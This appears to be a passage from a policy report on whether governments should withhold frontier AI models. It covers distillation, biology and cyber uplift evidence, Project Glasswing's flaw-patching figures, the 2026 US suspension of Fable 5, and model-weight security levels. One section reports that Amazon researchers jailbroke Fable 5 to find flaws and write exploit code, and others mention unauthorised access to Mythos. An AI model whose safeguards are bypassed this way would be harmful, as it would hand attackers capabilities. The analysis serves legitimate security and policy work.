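Withholding a model might itself lengthen the window by preventing distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers to a great many questions and trains its own model to imitate them. Distillation is often cheaper than discovering the same methods independently.

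Companies were selling most of their best models when the lags known so far were measured, so rivals may have been distilling those models throughout. If the strongest models were not for sale, rivals might fall further behind. If the lag, L, grew from four months to six, the harm averted would rise from 22 units to 31.

It is hard to know how large this effect is. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it outperformed GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. The site suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall, possibly because American models tend to refuse requests for attack code, so a model trained on their outputs has few examples to copy. If so, safeguards on a released model already limit what competitors can learn from it,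 and withholding the model completely would do less to limit their progress in hacking than in ordinary programming or science.

Withholding also leaves older models on sale, so competitors could keep learning from those. It might even help them, because customers who can't buy the best American models would buy from them instead and help pay for their next generation. The net effect on L is probably positive but could be small.

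### What the biology evidence suggests

A model might help someone make a biological weapon by supplying knowledge or by helping them carry out difficult laboratory work. Models already do very well on written tests of knowledge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that they outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

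Practical help is harder to measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on it. In the experiment, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their usual safety classifiers, which detect dangerous requests.

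Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the experiment found no significant benefit on its main measure. In the group with AI models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with AI models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

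So few people finished that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the data, they pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

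These figures give a crude estimate of p. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, novices could achieve about 70% as much without it. At the upper end of the range, they could achieve about 38% as much. With p at 0.7, the formula gives 11 units of harm averted in a four-month window instead of 22. Other things equal, p for a new model would be higher than these estimates, because criminals can use older AI models as well as the internet.

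There are good reasons not to rely on this conversion. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may be considerably more helpful. The participants were novices, and a trained biologist might ask better questions and spot wrong answers. The participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

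Comparisons between models also suggest that p was high in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On a test of practical biological know-how and troubleshooting, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Withholding the closed model would have kept little of that knowledge from outsiders. But OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, so similar scores don't prove that the marginal risk was zero.

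Overall, the evidence for a large marginal benefit to novices is weak, but there is very little evidence about newer models or skilled attackers. Biology may still deserve more caution than hacking because a successful biological attack could kill a very large number of people. Even a modest increase in the probability of such an attack might justify a few months' delay.

### What the cyber evidence suggests

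For hacking, p depends heavily on the task. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates these two steps.

Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen tests and found that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of it. At that point p was probably fairly low for attacks that needed a difficult exploit, because existing models could rarely write one.

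It was probably higher for finding flaws. Companies reported far more flaws after getting Mythos, but they were also spending much more on the search. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

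The value of p for a particular model also rises quickly as others catch up. The Decoder reports on a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks to measure the length of hacking tasks models could manage, based on how long a person would need. This length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail closed ones by about the same period, so an open model can typically manage tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

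GLM-5.3 had narrowed the gap by August. Axios reports that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger known flaws, but trailed them at developing full exploits. The exploit result is more informative, because Epoch AI suspects leading models are already close to the highest achievable score on CyberGym.

None of these tests gives a value for h. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders trying to expel the attacker, so success there doesn't guarantee success against a well-run bank. Sceptics of the warnings about Mythos pointed out that the release of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledged in February 2026 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned that this was not evidence of safety. The absence of disaster is some reason to doubt very high values of h for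 the models of that time, but not for later ones.

The form of release also affects h. In the worked example, publishing the weights adds 6 units of harm a month. If the model were instead offered through a monitored service that blocked two-thirds of that extra misuse, it would add 2 units a month, and withholding it entirely for four months would avert about 7 units instead of 22. Most of the reduction would come from keeping the weights private and running good safeguards, which a company can do without a state project.

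### Does delay help if defenders don't use it?

Some people argue that a delay is worthless unless defenders use it to prepare, because attackers will eventually get an equally capable model and will find the same weaknesses if nobody has fixed them by then.

This is right for some harms but too strong for others. If attackers can exploit each of a fixed set of software flaws only once, withholding the model postpones the damage by a few months but does not reduce it. But if they run new frauds every month, four months without the model means four months of smaller losses, even if defenders do nothing. The formula treats all harm as recurring, like the frauds, so it overstates the benefit of withholding where harm is only postponed.

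Preparation during the delay can prevent at least as much misuse as the delay itself. If repairs made in that time reduce later misuse from 10 units a month to 8, they prevent 24 units over the following year, slightly more than the 22 units a four-month delay prevents directly.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, make the argument more precise with a formal model of a race between attackers and defenders. Attackers must find a flaw and write an exploit, while defenders must find the flaw, write, test and release a fix, and then wait for users to install it. The weekly chance of success at each step depends on which AI model the person is using. An AI company decides when each side gets the new AI model, knowing that both will respond as well as they can.

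In this race a head start for defenders helps more than withholding the model from everyone. For a single flaw, the expected time for each uncertain step is one divided by its weekly chance of success. With the probabilities that Landolt and colleagues assign to Mythos Preview and its predecessor Opus 4.6, the expected times are roughly:

| Who has the new model | Attackers have an exploit | Defenders send out a repair |
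|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Neither side | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Defenders only | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Withholding AI from both attackers and defenders slows the attackers, but they still finish first. Defenders finish first only if they get early access. In the full model, which allows for several flaws and gradual installation, early access cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26.

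For the release of Mythos, with two flaws to repair, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for defenders would be about 168 days (five and a half months). That is roughly as long as the measured cyber lag, so an outside model might arrive before defenders had finished. Their calculation leaves out that possibility because it assumes that the company alone controls when attackers get better tools. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the probabilities came from a panel of AI-simulated experts and the result depends on an assumed cost of delay. The general case for a head start seems sound, since repairs take time that attackers don't need.

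How quickly people install repairs also matters, because a published repair gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Anthropic had Mythos Preview study 18 recent security repairs to the Firefox browser, and it produced 8 working exploits without human help. By October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox repairs that had not yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Landolt and colleagues use 63 days as the average time organisations take to fix known flaws, which leaves attackers plenty of time.

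People disagree about whether defenders can keep up with attackers if everyone has the same tools. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. His point supports delaying a model's release, but only if hospitals get help during the delay.

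A state project could fail on this point if officials kept the model for intelligence work and told nobody about the flaws it found.

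## What happened when frontier models were withheld in 2026?

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public but shared it with organisations that maintain important software, to give defenders the kind of head start that Landolt and colleagues' model supports. Two months later, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two newer models for 18 days, then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another model. These are the closest real cases to state-controlled withholding, though the restrictions were short.

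### Mythos Preview and its partners

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

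Anthropic expected other developers to match the model's capabilities soon, and feared that some would be less careful. It also had no safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. It therefore ruled out a general release for now and planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first.

Meanwhile, Project Glasswing gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. They could use it to search their own products and open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. This was trusted access, a much milder policy than withholding a model entirely.

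Access grew quickly. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. But it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so the programme had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

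The public got a version, Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that its safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards. The company later said it had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch. The delay may have allowed real progress on safeguards, although commercial pressure could also explain the timing.

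The least restricted version never went on general sale. When Anthropic upgraded both models in September, Fable 5.1 was open to everyone while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing's membership list with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

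### Finding flaws was faster than fixing them

In Glasswing's best-known result, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not give a matching total for repairs, so the 10,000 figure is evidence of how well the model finds flaws, but not of how much safer the partners became.

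Its figures for open-source software are more detailed. By 22 May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had rated them. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

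Anthropic's public dashboard tracks flaws of every severity. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied its May totals to a security mailing list. Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
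| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the November figures include flaws that other Claude models found and Anthropic had by then removed many duplicates, as it explains in *About this dashboard* (2026). Even so, between the two dates Anthropic reported roughly 150 flaws a week while maintainers patched about 23, and the backlog tripled. Not everything in the backlog is dangerous, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

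In May, Anthropic could reasonably attribute the low number of patches to the age of the reports. Security researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of the reports were newer than that. By November, the reports' age no longer explained much. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only about 39% of the 1,596 reported by then, or somewhat more if that count included duplicates. Anthropic's other explanation, that maintainers were already overloaded and some had asked it to slow down, remains more plausible.

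Anthropic also reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That figure is probably too low, because it can only include flaws that someone has already patched, and the easy ones tend to be patched first. In May, one serious flaw in seven had been patched. Users then need more time to install the patch. Nearly seven months after the launch, about the upper estimate for the delay window in hacking, most of the reported open-source flaws were apparently still there.

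Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did far better. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning an attacker could exploit them if a user merely visited a malicious page.

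The new model doesn't account for all of that increase. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Without the 271 found by the model, the total is still 152, about seven times the old average, so Mozilla's engineers had probably stepped up their search in other ways too. They had also been practising with AI models since February. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found all of the flaws. The model's advantage was speed, which an attacker with the same model would also have had.

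Mozilla could move quickly because its own staff maintain Firefox. Anthropic saw the same pattern among business customers of Claude Security, which scans code with the company's publicly available models. In three weeks, customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from the Mythos reports by then. These figures are not a fair comparison of the two models, since companies were fixing their own code and volunteers were not, but they suggest that a shortage of people to make repairs was a bigger obstacle than a shortage of powerful models.

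A government could search the country's software with a withheld model and report the flaws, as Anthropic did, but the volunteers who maintain the software might not read most of the reports. The government could also pay for repairs, which would help, but it could do that without owning a model. Officials might also keep some flaws secret for use in espionage, for which the NSA has reportedly used Mythos.

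### Who checked the numbers?

In June, Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" about Anthropic's data in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. Almost nobody had patched the dangerous flaws, and he called the company's refusal to release details a big problem because it meant asking for trust. Anthropic argues that publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. This is true, and most security researchers also withhold such details.

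The evidence can look more independent than it is when sources reuse the same figures. The Cloud Security Alliance, for example, calculated a repair rate of about 6% from Anthropic's May figures. Mozilla's count is better evidence because the company knows what it repaired, but Mozilla was also a partner in the work. The six security firms that reviewed the open-source flaws were working for Anthropic.

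For each flaw on its public list, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full report. Once the flaw is no longer secret, Anthropic publishes the report, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the report hasn't changed since the hash was published. The hash doesn't show whether the flaw was important or whether an attacker would ever have found it.

### The export-control order of 12 June

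At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if nothing leaves the country.

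The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not require it to cut off. Its other models stayed available.

The government's letter cited national security without giving details. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

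Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It tested weaker models on the same material and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the behaviour Amazon found added almost no risk beyond that of other models, and withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to stop anyone from repeating it.

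Anthropic had money at stake and ran these tests itself, so the results warrant some caution. It also reports that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That counts in Anthropic's favour, though it is still Anthropic's account of CAISI's findings.

The government's caution is easier to defend given what officials might have known at the time. They had evidence that one jailbreak method worked on a model with dangerous skills behind its safeguards, and may not have known whether a slightly different method would expose those skills. A short suspension could be reasonable while they found out. An order that gave no reasons and took effect within hours is harder to defend. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process. It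 warned that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new releases if the standard applied to everyone, since no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The withdrawal came 18 days after the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). That phrase could cover much more than hacking.

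The government gained a new safeguard and commitments from Anthropic. The company trained a safety filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks proactively. The company promised designated officials earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

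Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easy the method is to discover. Amazon's finding would presumably score very low on the first measure. If officials had agreed on such a scale before June, they might have asked for the new filter and left the model on sale.

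### Allies and defenders lost access too

The order treated an engineer at a British hospital the same as a Russian spy. Anthropic mentioned no exception for allied governments when it described the order, even though the UK's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The company had also just invited organisations in more than 15 countries into Glasswing. Access to Mythos 5 began to return on 26 June, starting with Americans. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the remaining domestic and foreign partners.

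The suspension probably did only modest damage to defenders. The order named just two models, both three days old. Partners could therefore presumably keep using Mythos Preview, and few would have reorganised their work around its successor so soon. A suspension after a year of use would have been much worse. The lasting effect may be on trust, because foreign customers have now seen Washington remove American models from their systems on a Friday evening. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

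A state project would increase this dependence, because allies could not buy the model and would have to ask the government that owned it for access or results. That government might well agree to requests from close allies, but the June order suggests that it could overlook them when acting in a hurry.

### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

The next intervention was the first in which the US government asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a small set of approved partners. Axios' source said officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

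TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration would approve customers case by case. The aim was to let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. It was unclear what a customer had to do to qualify. The arrangement gave the administration a lot of discretion even though it had no legal force. OpenAI had good reason to cooperate because it had seen Anthropic lose two models that month.

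OpenAI began the limited launch on 26 June and objected to it in the same announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI accepted the request because it saw this as the quickest way to a wider release, which it expected within weeks.

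The evidence about the danger was mixed. OpenAI claimed that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits while using about a third as much output. However, in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying out attacks from start to finish. If so, a limited launch would hold back defenders at least as much as attackers, though OpenAI, like Anthropic, was judging a product it wanted to sell.

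The launch is further evidence that one company's restraint is useful only for a short time. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI claimed to match Mythos on one test. The government held back both companies that month, Anthropic with a binding order that lasted 18 days and OpenAI with a request.

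### How could anyone tell whether attacks fell?

None of these figures shows whether criminals broke into fewer systems. Glasswing combined two policies, giving the model to defenders and keeping it from everyone else, and the repairs are evidence only about the first. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale on 7 April, Mozilla would still have found its 271 flaws, but attackers would have been searching for them at the same time. The benefit of withholding is the prevention of whatever damage those attackers would have done, which can't be estimated from a list of patches.

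Glasswing's staggered growth offers a chance to measure how access affected defenders. About 50 organisations had the model in April and May, while about 150 others got it in June or later. In an invented example, successful break-ins fall from 40 a month to 28 in the first group, a 30% drop, and from 60 to 54 in the second, a 10% drop. If the second group shows what would have happened to the first without access, then access accounts for the other 20 percentage points.

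This comparison would have problems. Anthropic chose the first partners because their software was so important, and many have excellent security teams, so their break-ins might have followed a different trend even without access. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a water company in the second group also becomes safer, so the comparison would understate the benefit of access. The organisations would also have to count break-ins in the same way and share the results, which companies are often reluctant to do.

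Measuring the effect on attackers is harder. For each serious break-in, investigators would need to record which flaw the attacker used, whether a patch already existed, and whether there were signs of help from an AI model. They could then count the attacks that need Mythos-level skill and the simpler ones, before and after criminals could get a comparable model. If the difficult attacks rose sharply afterwards and the simpler ones didn't, withholding had probably been preventing some of the difficult ones. The reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview would complicate this comparison, since the restriction may not have kept everyone out.

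As each flaw on Anthropic's published list becomes public, security companies could search their old records for attempts to exploit it. Many attempts before the patch would mean that criminals already knew about the flaw and repairing it stopped real attacks. If there were almost none, the repair may still prevent future attacks, but it would be weak evidence that anyone was in immediate danger. Researchers could also run weaker public models on the unrepaired code. The more of the same flaws those models can find, the less Anthropic achieved by withholding the stronger one.

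The June order is a poor natural experiment, even though it made a frontier model unavailable to everyone on a known date and the model later came back. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, its safeguards already blocked most hacking requests, and criminals could still use every other model. The 18-day period was also too short. If relevant break-ins averaged 100 a month, about 60 would occur in that time, and chance could easily move that number up or down by 15. Even a drop of a quarter might go unnoticed, and few people would expect the loss of one well-guarded model to have an effect that large.

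## Can a state project keep a withheld model from being stolen or leaked?

A government could probably guard a frontier model better than companies do now, especially against criminals. It is much less clear whether a government could keep out another great power, or whether it would have to own the model to protect it. The evidence comes from expert assessments of company security, a breach involving Anthropic's model in April 2026, and two secrets the US government failed to keep: the design of the atomic bomb and a hacking tool that later disrupted British hospitals.

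### What a thief could take

A thief who copies the weights has the model permanently, without its safeguards, and can run it cheaply. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited an estimate that generating about 750 words costs less than half a cent, while OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4. If the thief publishes the weights, anyone can get the model and withholding has failed completely. A foreign intelligence service would more likely keep them to itself. Criminals would then be no better off, but the project would have lost its lead over that country.

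An intruder might instead use the model without stealing its weights. The holder can end this by closing the account, so the damage depends on how soon someone notices. Until then, the intruder can misuse the model or save its answers for distillation.

A rival could also learn the methods used to make the model, such as a better way to train it or select its data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that stolen methods are useless without chips, data and skilled engineers. But a country that has all three can use the methods in every model it builds afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year's worth of secret methods would help almost as much as tripling the number of chips.

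Methods are also harder to guard than weights. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage, so copying them takes time and may set off an alarm. A valuable method may be short enough for someone to overhear in conversation, and it also exists in code, documents and the memories of everyone who worked on it. A project could therefore keep its weights safe and still lose its lead if a researcher revealed its methods.

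### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, then defined five security levels (SLs) for model weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
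| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

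SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much effort the attacker makes. The leading states can carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but they attempt only a handful at the highest priority. A secret state project to build the world's strongest AI would almost certainly be a target of one of those.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

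### Where the companies stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, describes security at the frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. If this is right, the companies can probably stop a criminal gang but not a determined intelligence service. The rating is one writer's judgement, and no outside body has published an audit to confirm it. It does fit Anthropic's claim, quoted in the blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, to have strong protection against organised cybercrime and corporate espionage, which are SL3 threats.

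Anthropic also had two accidental leaks in March 2026. First, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview before the company had announced it. Then Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither leak included any model weights, but both suggest that a company can adopt advanced protections, as Anthropic has begun to do, and still make basic mistakes.

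On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a handful of people from a private Discord group gained access to the model. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 23 April that they had been using it ever since and still had access. They used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the breach affected its own systems. All these reports rely on Bloomberg's, which relied on what the group said about itself.

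The group gained access to the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. But they got in on the first day of a programme whose purpose was to control who had the model. Vetting 50 organisations is much easier than vetting everyone who works for them. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, guessed that thousands of people at the partner companies had access, which made a leak almost inevitable.

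Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in. That is speculation, though a spy would have had good reason to stay quiet, whereas members of this group spoke to journalists. The restriction also kept out an important defender. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* points out that CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure from hackers, had no access when the group got in.

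### What a government could add

A government's clearest advantage over a company is in vetting staff. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group working with AI companies and security specialists, has drafted a standard for the highest level of AI security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff vetting and monitoring, which they call the strongest feasible private version of government clearances, but they don't know whether it would be enough. Government investigators can consult police and intelligence records that a company can't see, and counter-intelligence officers may learn from their sources abroad that a rival has recruited a staff member.

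Isolation is the other big advantage, and withholding a model makes it easier. RAND considered it infeasible to use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a capable state. A company that sells a model needs some connection between the weights and its customers, whereas a project with no customers can disconnect the weights completely. The draft standard puts the weights in small, isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, and physically limits how fast data can leave. At one megabyte a second, for example, sending out a five-terabyte file would take about 58 days, giving guards time to notice.

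The benefit of isolating the model depends on who uses it. If ministries, military bases and intelligence agencies all want access from their own offices, the project will need connections to those places, and each connection is another possible way in. Isolation also slows research. Thiergart and colleagues warn that training one model across several distant sites might become impossible under their rules.

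A state project wouldn't have all this protection on its first day. The task force thinks SL5 will be achievable in 2028 or 2029 only if companies start work now, because secure buildings and chips take years to develop. A government that took over development in 2027 would at first depend on the companies' existing data centres and staff. If one of the researchers was already a spy, they might move into the state project with the others. Strict clearance rules could exclude many of the foreign nationals who work at American AI companies.

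Competition gives companies a reason to delay expensive security. A company that isolates its weights when its rivals don't may fall behind them, and the post on Anthropic's claims argues that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 by itself. A state project without domestic competitors would face less of this pressure, although it might still be racing a foreign project. A law requiring the same security of every company would also remove most of the pressure.

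Much of the remaining help doesn't require state ownership either. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who accepted that hostile states are too powerful for any one company to handle. The proposals include giving companies classified warnings, paying for protections that make no commercial sense, and adapting government vetting to AI staff. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important measure. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI laboratories, so they have an interest in more spending. Still, only a government can credibly threaten to retaliate against a foreign government, and that threat could protect a private laboratory as well as a public one.

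*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from the US think tank IFP, calls for a national effort to reach the highest security level. Such an effort could give companies the facilities and technology they lack without giving officials control over their models.

### Is one project safer than several?

Supporters of a single project often argue that a country can defend one site better than many. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that one project has fewer separate security systems that could fail and can spend more on each. But it may also provoke more serious attacks, and earlier, before its defences are ready. A foreign government that sees the United States concentrate its AI development in one project has good reason to think the result is worth stealing.

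If each serious attempt at theft succeeds with probability *a*, and attackers make *n* independent attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*. The table uses invented figures.

| Arrangement | Attempts in a year | Chance of success for each | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, no state help | 3 | 10% | 27% |
| Three companies, equal state help | 3 | 5% | 14% |
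| One state project, attackers make one attempt | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| One state project, attackers concentrate on it | 3 | 5% | 14% |

The single project looks much safer only if attackers make fewer attempts when there are fewer targets. If they make the same number of attempts, all against the project, that advantage disappears, and to be safer the project must be harder to steal from than each of the companies would have been with state help. It might be, because skilled counter-intelligence officers are scarce and a government could assign its best ones to the project.

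State help may also reach companies unevenly. If each attempt to steal one company's weights still had a 15% chance of success, and attackers made all three attempts there, the chance of a theft would rise to 39%. This is a strong argument for enforcing a minimum security standard but a weaker one for a merger, because the least secure company may not have the best model, while a thief who broke into the single project would get the country's best model.

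A state project could be so large that it loses the security benefit of having one site. Forethought points out that some risks grow with the number of people and buildings, not the number of projects. A crash programme that hires thousands of extra engineers and contractors could have more potential spies than the companies it replaces, and each extra ministry with access adds more.

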